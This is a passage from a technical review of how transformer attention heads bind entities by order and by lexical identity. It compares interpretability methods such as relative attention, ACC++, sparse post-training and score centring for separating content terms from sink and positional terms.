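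The mean gap might matter more in another experiment from the same work. Filter heads attend to the items in a list that belong to a requested category. For each of five categories, Lee and colleagues compared items in the category with items outside it, and all five matrices had rank one. A contrast for fruit uses questions about fruit, so the query hardly varies, and the mean gap alone would give rank one. A head that attended more to fruit regardless of the question would also give rank one. Queries for different categories form separate clusters that line up with the keys of the same category, which is better evidence of a match between query and key.

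Subtracting the average query first would remove the mean gap, along with every preference that doesn't depend on the query. A large singular value would still not guarantee a large effect on attention. The average score of matched keys exceeds that of mismatched keys by

$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Delta C)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\sum_m \sigma_m\, u_m^\top v_m.$$

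If $u_m$ and $v_m$ are orthogonal, the query and key vary together in these directions, but this adds nothing to the difference in scores. The exchanges of key components are therefore important evidence.

### Order of mention or position?

An order-ID resembles a positional term but responds differently when the question changes. If the jam prompt asks about the hat instead of the jam, a positional kernel still favours the same label, but the order-ID in the query changes from "first" to "second", so its match moves from "Z" to "O". Removing the order-ID as a nuisance would remove part of what connects the jam to its box.

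The order-ID could still point to a token position rather than a place in the list. Template prompts cannot distinguish the two because their clauses all have the same length. Suppose the jam prompt had a third object, with labels 25, 18 and 11 tokens before the final "Box". A pointer to the second label and a pointer to "18 tokens back" would then lead to the same box. If a seven-token remark came before the question, the labels would be 32, 25 and 18 tokens away. The pointer to "18 tokens back" would now lead to the third label, and only the pointer to the second label would still lead to the correct box.

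A remark at the beginning would change every token's position but none of these distances, so a good test needs filler in several places and in varying amounts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues added up to 500 tokens of filler between neighbouring clauses, which makes the text more natural, but order and distance still increase together. As the filler grew, the lexical signal weakened, and answers at or near the clause indicated by the order-ID became slightly more common. With 10,000 tokens of filler in total, the order-ID was nearly useless in the first half of the list, except for the first clause.

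Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, separated order from distance on the query side. The texts state facts such as "Petra eats the buckwheat" and then ask about one of them. Zhou measured how the vector at the last token changes when the question moves from one fact to another, for example from the first to the second, and averaged this change over many texts. Adding the average to the last token's vector in a new text with four facts made the model give the content of the indicated fact in 84% of cases in Qwen2.5-7B, 54% in Gemma 3 4B and 36% in Llama 3.1 8B. Random changes of the same size almost never had this effect.

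When filler made order and token distance point to different facts, adding the vector made the model select the fact in the right place in the order more often than the one at the right distance. The difference was 72 percentage points in Qwen and smaller in the other two models. Removing facts from the end of the list brought the remaining facts closer to the question but barely changed the vector's direction, which suggests that the model counts from the start of the list.

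Another test used facts with two subjects, as in "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear." Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. In Qwen, a vector chosen by the order of the facts selected the indicated content in 65% of cases, while one chosen by the order of the names never did. Vectors chosen by fact order succeeded in 34% of cases in Gemma and 12% in Llama. So the "order of mention" that the model uses is the order of the stated facts, not of tokens or names.

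Zhou concludes that models find a fact by its order and not by the name in the question. This seems too strong for the lists of 20 clauses, where the lexical signal matters a lot. Zhou's main experiments use four facts, where order-IDs work best. In the layers where Zhou intervened, the identity of the named person adds at most 0.10 to the share of variance that order explains. But a signal that explains little variance can still determine which of two boxes the model chooses.

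The experiments with added vectors also concern only the query, so they do not show whether the keys contain an order-ID or a position that happens to match it. Repeating Lee and colleagues' order contrast on prompts with varied spacing would help tell these apart, because a key direction that follows token position would no longer line up with the order in the query.

*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) kept the order in which entities first appeared in a text and shuffled their later mentions. The overall geometry of the binding signals stayed similar, although individual points moved. This suggests that the signals depend more on the order of introduction than on the surface order of tokens, but the evidence comes from comparing plots.

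Even if an order-ID is not a token position, the model has to compute it from position. Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, examined what happens when a model has less positional information. They compared three versions of a model with 665 million parameters, trained with the same settings. In two of them, half of the layers are local, so each token can attend only to the 128 nearest tokens. They ran the copying experiment on lists of boxes and also trained linear classifiers to read the place in the list and the matching object from the vectors at the answer tokens:

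| Rotary embeddings | Answers by order-ID | Answers by lexical signal | Place read correctly | Object read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In every layer, no local layers | 17.6% | 56.6% | 94.8% | 99.0% |
| In every layer, half of them local | 19.4% | 46.6% | 91.6% | 98.8% |
| Only in the local layers | 10.0% | 68.6% | 82.7% | 99.4% |

Removing rotary embeddings from the global layers weakened the order-ID but left the lexical signal intact. The same pattern appears across 22 released models. The order-ID explained more answers than either of the other two signals in all 13 models that use the same rotary embeddings in every layer, and fewer than the lexical or the reflexive signal in all nine that vary them between layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the order-ID accounted for about 37% of the answers that any of the three signals explained, the lowest share among the 13. This may be why the lexical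 part was larger in Lee and colleagues' example.

Losing the order-ID seems to reduce accuracy. Enouen and Galhotra also tested their small models on finding one key among four, each made of four words. When the keys had no words in common, the model with rotary embeddings throughout was right 97.0% of the time, and the one with rotary embeddings only in local layers 88.2%. When the keys shared two words, accuracy fell to 84.6% and 57.4%. An order-ID can distinguish two entries that look alike, which is difficult with a purely lexical signal. The experiment does not prove that the order-ID caused the difference, since the models may differ in other ways.

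### Names and order in GPT-2 small

An earlier decomposition shows a single head using order and identity together. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as one in which John gives Mary a drink. Each name is bound to a role, either giver or receiver. Late heads called name movers attend from the last word to a name and copy it.

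The researchers described each sentence by three properties: the receiver's name, the giver's name, and which of the two comes first. They built a feature for every value of each property by averaging a head's query or key vectors over all sentences with that value and subtracting the overall average. With $p$ and $p'$ running over the three properties, the score is then approximately

$$s \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\Big(\bar q + \sum_p q_p\Big)^{\!\top}\Big(\bar k + \sum_{p'} k_{p'}\Big).$$

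The averages $\bar q$ and $\bar k$ have their own terms, so the decomposition separates a standing preference for one name from the matches between features. A contrast without centring can mix the two. The product of the averages can still be higher for one name, because the keys at the two names have different averages.

In head 0 of layer 10 (L10H0), most feature pairs had values close to zero. Three kinds stood out: the giver's name in the query with the giver's name in the key, the receiver's name with the receiver's name, and order with order. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the matches between names reduce the head's attention to both people, and that only the order features determine which one it chooses. They expected reduced attention to the giver, whose name the model should not repeat, but not to the receiver. Two name movers in layer 9 do not suppress the receiver's name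 and pass it on to L10H0's query, so part of the query already contains the right answer.

If one removed every order-related term as a nuisance, the remaining terms in L10H0 would lower the attention scores of both names without clearly favoring Mary. Order and position are again hard to separate, because the templates keep the names at the same token positions. Whenever Mary comes first, "Mary" is also at the same position. Makelov and colleagues say that their results also hold when the templates shift the names, which suggests that fixed token positions are not essential.

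They also tested whether ordinary sparse autoencoders find the same features. In the queries of L10H0, removing the giver's name changes the model's preference between the two names about as much as removing the receiver's name does. But the autoencoders learned many features for individual receivers and few for individual givers. The receiver features are slightly larger, and when the researchers shrank them, the autoencoders found more giver features. A strong order or position feature might hide a weaker lexical signal in the same way, even if the head needs both to choose the right entity.

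## Which methods separate the content terms from the rest?

Contrasting matched and mismatched keys, as Lee and colleagues do, can isolate a binding signal, but only if the researcher already knows to look for it. A more general method would remove every term unrelated to content from any head's scores on any prompt. Existing methods remove only some of these terms. The most developed ones compare the key that receives the attention with the other keys, which removes row constants but leaves the distance and sink terms.

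### Comparing one key with the others

The first version of this approach still used the raw score. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, took the matrix that combines a head's queries and keys in GPT-2 small and split it into singular directions:

$$W_Q^\top W_K = \sum_m \sigma_m\, u_m v_m^\top, \qquad \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\;s_{ij} = \sum_m \sigma_m\,(u_m^\top x_i)(v_m^\top x_j).$$

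The attention score becomes a sum of 64 terms, one for each dimension of the head. To include the learned biases, the researchers gave every token vector an extra coordinate that is always 1. The directions come from the head's weights, so there is no dictionary to train.

For each pair of tokens, one method treats the largest set of attention-score terms that adds up to zero or less as noise and keeps the rest. In a test on 256 sentences, such as one in which John gives Mary a drink, this usually left at most 20 terms, and often only two or three.

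A raw score also includes row constants, which this method could count as signal even though they don't affect attention. Franco and Crovella also left out attention to the first token, so this version could not show how the sink works.

Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, replaced the raw score with relative attention, which is a key's score minus the average score of all the other keys. If the query can attend to $n$ keys, it is

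$$\tilde s_{ij} = s_{ij} - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j'\neq j} s_{ij'}.$$

Any term that adds the same amount to every key's score now cancels. Relative attention is positive whenever a key gets more than an equal share of the attention, $1/n$. The reverse is not true, because a key can score well above the average and still get almost no attention if another key scores much higher.

Relative attention is linear in the scores, so the singular directions split it as well. With $\bar x_{-j}$ for the average vector of the other keys,

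$$\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\;\tilde s_{ij} = \sum_m \sigma_m\,(u_m^\top x_i)\;v_m^\top(x_j - \bar x_{-j}).$$

Franco and Crovella's method keeps the smallest set of directions whose terms add up to the relative attention, then finds the earlier heads and layers that wrote into those directions. The goal is to find a small set of components and directions without which the head would not have attended to the token. They call this attention-causal communication (ACC).

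*Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, a summary of the work, reports that very few directions were needed. Removing the signals changed the model's performance on the task, even though the residual-stream vectors before and after removal had very high cosine similarity. The intervention is therefore much more targeted than deleting a whole head.

Some of the signals implement the attention sink. In GPT-2, these "control signals" are on the key side, which fits the earlier evidence that the sink depends on the first token's key. In Gemma 2 2B, they are on the query side. There they might switch heads on and off depending on the query, or they might be a component present in every query that acts as a constant threshold, in place of the learned query bias that Gemma 2 lacks. To tell which, one would have to check whether the signal varies from one query to the next.

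The method can thus identify some directions as belonging to the sink, but it does not remove them. A sink may be easy to find this way. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) trained a toy model on a task in which the attention head sometimes has to do nothing. The model developed a sink, and the first singular value of its query-key matrix was much more dominant than in a control model that did not need a sink.

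### Do singular directions match features?

A singular direction may not correspond to any recognisable feature. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, examined this in a toy model whose features they could observe directly. The model had to store 20 features in 10 dimensions, and its single head had to attend whenever the query contained one particular feature and the key contained another. After training, the head's matrix had one large singular value, and the two singular vectors for that value pointed along those two features.

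When the head had to recognise several feature pairs, each pair got its own direction until the head ran out of dimensions. The least important pairs then shared a direction, so the head could confuse them.

The researchers also proved that, with a single feature pair, the singular vectors match the two features exactly if all the features are spread evenly in space. Features in GPT-2 appear to be far from evenly spread, judging by the entries of an autoencoder's dictionary. When the researchers made the toy features almost as uneven, their average cosine similarity with the singular vectors was still above 0.75.

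Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so the researchers tested a prediction instead. If a head attends because of one or two features, a few directions should account for most of the relative attention. In the toy model, this was true when a relevant feature pair was present, but the contributions were spread much more evenly when there was none.

They then followed 12 attention heads through the training of Pythia-160M, using a sentence in which Simon gives Andrew a basketball. Earlier work had linked all 12 to this task. Their relative attention became more concentrated during training, and by the end one to four directions were typically enough to reach the total. The concentration disappeared when the researchers randomly rotated the singular vectors, which leaves the singular values unchanged, so it does not come from a few large singular values.

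Here, one term can be "enough" to give the total even when the others are large, because the others can cancel. If the terms are 5, 4 and −4, the first alone equals the total of 5, but removing only the −4 would raise the total to 9.

One of the 12 is a previous-token head, which attends from "and" to "Simon". A sparse decomposition therefore shows that few directions matter, but not that they represent content. The largest terms also often came from the smallest singular values, so keeping only a head's directions with the largest singular values could preserve the sink and discard the binding.

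Rotary embeddings also make the separation harder because the query-key matrix changes with distance. In a rotary version of the toy model, three feature pairs had the same effect at every distance, and the effect of a fourth rose and fell with distance. All four aligned with the singular vectors of the unrotated matrix, so the distance-dependent pair could not be identified by alignment. It could be identified by rotation speed, because it ended up in the rotary coordinates whose speed matched the rise and fall of its effect, while the other three ended up in slower ones.

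### From relative attention to the real attention weight

Relative attention gives every other key the same weight in the average, whether or not it competes for attention. Suppose the final "Box" in the jam prompt gives BOS a score of 6, "Z" a score of 3, "O" a score of 2 and each of the remaining 22 tokens a score of −8. Here is what happens to "Z" if some of these scores change:

| Change | Relative attention of "Z" | Attention on "Z" |
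|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 4.7% |
| The 22 low scores drop from −8 to −12 | 13.7 | 4.7% |
| BOS drops from 6 to 1 | 10.2 | 67% |

A change among tokens that get no attention raises the relative attention of "Z" by more than a third. Switching off the sink multiplies the actual attention by 14 but barely changes the relative attention. A decomposition of relative attention would therefore greatly overstate the effect of the first change and greatly understate that of the second.

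Relative attention also reflects more than binding. "O" has a relative attention of 9.0, so most of the 10 points for "Z" come from the difference between labels and words such as "the". Subtracting the score of "O" from that of "Z" would be more informative, because the sink and any equal preference for capital letters would cancel. The result would still include the effect of distance, and the researcher has to know which key is the relevant competitor.

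*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) improved the method by measuring the actual attention weight. In this version, ACC++, each candidate signal is what one earlier head or layer wrote along one singular direction. The method estimates how much each candidate raises the attention weight, including through its effect on competing keys. It then removes candidates one at a time, starting with the strongest, and recomputes the softmax after each removal. When the weight falls below a threshold, the method stops and takes the removed candidates as the explanation.

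ACC++ can detect a sink that the query controls. If a feature at the final "Box" lowers the score of BOS, ACC++ would count that feature as a cause of the attention on "Z". But it would list the feature alongside the signals that match the jam to its box, so someone would still have to tell them apart.

The resulting explanations are much smaller than those of the 2025 method. On sentences like the one about Simon and Andrew, the average number of connections between components fell in all three models:

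| Model | Connections, ACC | Connections, ACC++ | Signals with a reliable description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 639 | 154 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 354 | 147 | 50% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 7,086 | 215 | 31% |

Most of the signals use only one singular direction. Removing these signals often affected the model's answers, even though the residual-stream vectors kept a cosine similarity of about 0.99 with the originals.

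The last column comes from an automated test. A language model wrote a short description of each signal, and a judge model checked whether the description fitted the signal's strongest examples better than random ones. A description counts as reliable if it does better than chance, so it may still be vague or incomplete.

One of these descriptions shows why it can be wrong to remove everything that looks positional. In the sentence "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads in GPT-2 small mark "Kelly" with a signal that the language model described as "second item in a parallel pair". Head 9 of layer 9 (L9H9) then attends to "Kelly" because the last word carries a matching signal. When the right name comes first, the same head relies on more general cues about the structure of the sentence. The signal for "Kelly" resembles an order-ID, so a filter that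 removed all order information would also remove the signal the head used to find the right name.

ACC++ does not separate distance from content in rotary models either. It rotates each token's vector before multiplying it by a fixed query-key matrix, and the rotated vector combines what the token represents with its position. Rotating first means that each head needs only one set of singular directions, whereas the older method needed one for every distance.

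Franco, Rohr and colleagues mention two other limitations. They choose the threshold by a rule of thumb, and their method does not trace what caused a feed-forward layer to write a signal. If such a layer wrote "goes with the jam" into the vector at "Z", the explanation would stop at that layer.

### Training a model to attend to fewer tokens

Instead of analysing a dense attention pattern, one can change the model so that there is less to analyse. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, added a gate to every link between a query and a key. The gate is either open or closed, and the head's output becomes

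$$o_i = \sum_j g_{ij}\,\alpha_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad g_{ij} \sim \text{Bernoulli}\big(\sigma(q_i^\top k_j)\big).$$

They then continued training existing models with a penalty on the expected number of open gates. The strength of the penalty adjusts automatically to keep the model's loss close to a chosen target:

| Model | Original loss | Target loss | Links still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
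| OLMo-7B | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

Both models ended within 0.01 of their targets. The GPT-2 texts were 64 tokens long, so a query in a given head had on average at most 0.14 open links, which means that most heads attend to no token most of the time. A preliminary test with Llama 3.2 1B on texts of up to 8,192 tokens also left about 0.4% of the links open. Its accuracy on two retrieval tasks was almost the same as that of a normally trained version, at 91.9% against 91.8% on one and 92.2% against 92.5% on the other.

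Extra training that made the models sparse also made it much easier to list the parts responsible for a given behaviour. Draye and colleagues counted how many heads or links they had to keep to explain 90% of a model's preference for the right answer. Across several tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links. To copy a string of letters, GPT-2 needed 61 heads before the extra training and 9 after.

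The copying task doesn't show whether the remaining heads match content. Every letter in the prompt recurs after the same number of tokens, so an induction head and a head that attends at a fixed distance would produce the same pattern.

There is some evidence that feature pairs explain the remaining links. On a prompt that asks for the opposite of "large", five heads in the sparse GPT-2 accounted for 80% of the connection between the features for "large" and the answer "small", compared with more than forty heads in the original model. The queries of these five heads depended mainly on features for text in quotation marks, and their keys on features for "large" and "opposite". Over ten prompts, explaining 90% of a connection between features took on average 16.1 times fewer query-key links in the sparse model than in the original.

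So there are far fewer scores to explain. It is less clear whether each one also has a simpler explanation, because Draye and colleagues do not compare how many feature pairs a single score needs in the two models. Even if the only open link from the final "Box" led to "Z", it could still be open because of the distance between them. One would have to swap the jam and the hat to find out.

The extra training also greatly reduced attention to BOS. In the sparse GPT-2, BOS gets attention mainly in the first three layers and almost none from layer 5 onwards, while in the original model attention to BOS stays high. This makes sense because a head that can close its gates, like one with sigmoid attention, does not need a sink. However, the gate acts after the softmax, so a high BOS score could still reduce the weights of the other tokens even if the gate to BOS is closed. The sink may therefore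 still be present in the scores.

The gate also depends on terms that normally cancel in the softmax. Adding 5 to every product $q_i^\top k_j$ in a row leaves the softmax weights unchanged, but it raises a gate's chance of opening from 5% to 88% if its product was −3. A decomposition of a sparse model therefore has to keep the terms that pair query features with the key bias, because they can determine whether the head attends to anything.

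An explanation of the sparse model may not apply to the original. On two tasks, only about 40 to 50% of the most important heads in GPT-2 were the same before and after the extra training. For individual links, the overlap was 5 to 10%, compared with 2 to 5% for randomly matched heads. Draye and colleagues do not see this as a failure, because they want a model that works more simply rather than a simplified picture of the old one, but it is a serious drawback for someone who wants to know how the original GPT-2 finds the jam.

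### Dropping, centring and subtracting

The remaining corrections are simple enough to apply to any table of scores. Each can also remove something that the head uses.

The simplest way to remove the sink is to leave out the BOS column and renormalise the other weights. This leaves the ratio of "Z" to "O" unchanged.

But the correction hides the difference between a head that is nearly off and one that is on. In the jam prompt, a head that sends 94% of its attention to BOS would look just as focused on "Z" as one that sends 9% to BOS. In Ran-Milo's trigger task, the head would even appear to attend selectively to the other tokens at positions where it does nothing.

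The first column can also contain information about position. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* finds that some heads in rotary models obtain absolute position by attending to the first token, whose vector depends only on itself. In other cases, the column contains ordinary content. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* describes sinks that broadcast information to many later tokens. If a model has no BOS token and the prompt starts with "Jam is in box Z", dropping the first column would remove the scores for "Jam".

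Centring each row is nearly the same as computing relative attention, which is the centred score multiplied by $n/(n-1)$. Centring preserves the attention pattern, provided the row contains everything in the softmax.

That condition fails in the GPT-OSS models if one leaves out their learned threshold, which belongs to no token. If a feature at the final "Box" raises every token's score by 3 points, the tokens take a larger share of the attention relative to the threshold, and "Z" receives more. Centring the token scores alone would erase this effect, as would dropping BOS before centring the rest. Centring also relies on the softmax, and *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention* (2026) points out that faster, linear approximations of attention break the exact cancellation along each row.

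One can remove a preference for certain distances by fitting a positional kernel and subtracting its logarithm from the scores. Gibson's approximation provides a suitable kernel for the first layer of GPT-2. For a rotary model, one could use the average score at each distance, but the result depends on the texts. Suppose a head adds 1 point to "Z" because the jam is in box Z, and every prompt in the sample asks about the jam. The label 18 tokens back then always scores 1 point higher, so this point becomes part of the fitted kernel, and the subtraction removes the binding term completely. If half of the prompts ask about the hat instead, each label gets half a point on average, and the subtraction preserves the difference between the labels.

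Even a correct positional kernel can be part of how the head finds the answer. In "The jam is in box Z. Now the jam is in box O.", both labels go with the jam, so a lexical signal may support them equally. A preference for the nearer label would give the right answer, and subtracting that preference would leave a tie. Urrutia and colleagues' task of finding the last occurrence of a repeated symbol has the same structure.

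In rotary models, subtracting one kernel also leaves the effect of distance on individual matches, which can still weaken or reverse them.

### The remedies side by side

Row constants are the same for every key, while standing preferences favour some keys whatever the query.

| Method | Terms removed | Terms left | Supervision needed | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive covariance | Whatever matched and mismatched keys share | The chosen signal and anything that varies with it | Prompt pairs for a known feature | Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen 3-4B |
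| Relative attention, split by singular vectors | Row constants | Distance, sink, standing preferences, content | A head and a pair of tokens | GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M, Gemma 2 2B |
| ACC++ | Row constants, differences among keys without attention | Distance, sink, standing preferences, content | The same, plus a threshold | GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M, Gemma 2 2B |
| Sparse post-training | Over 99% of links, most attention on BOS | Distance, previous-token structure, content, row constants | Further training on ordinary text | GPT-2, OLMo-7B, Llama 3.2 1B |
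| Dropping BOS | Sink, including any switching by the query | Distance, standing preferences, content | None | Exact for any softmax head |
| Centring each row | Row constants | Distance, sink, standing preferences, content | None | Exact for any softmax head |
| Subtracting a positional kernel | Average preference for each distance | Sink, standing preferences, content, effects of distance on single matches | Texts in which distance and content vary separately | GPT-2 small, six heads in the first layer |
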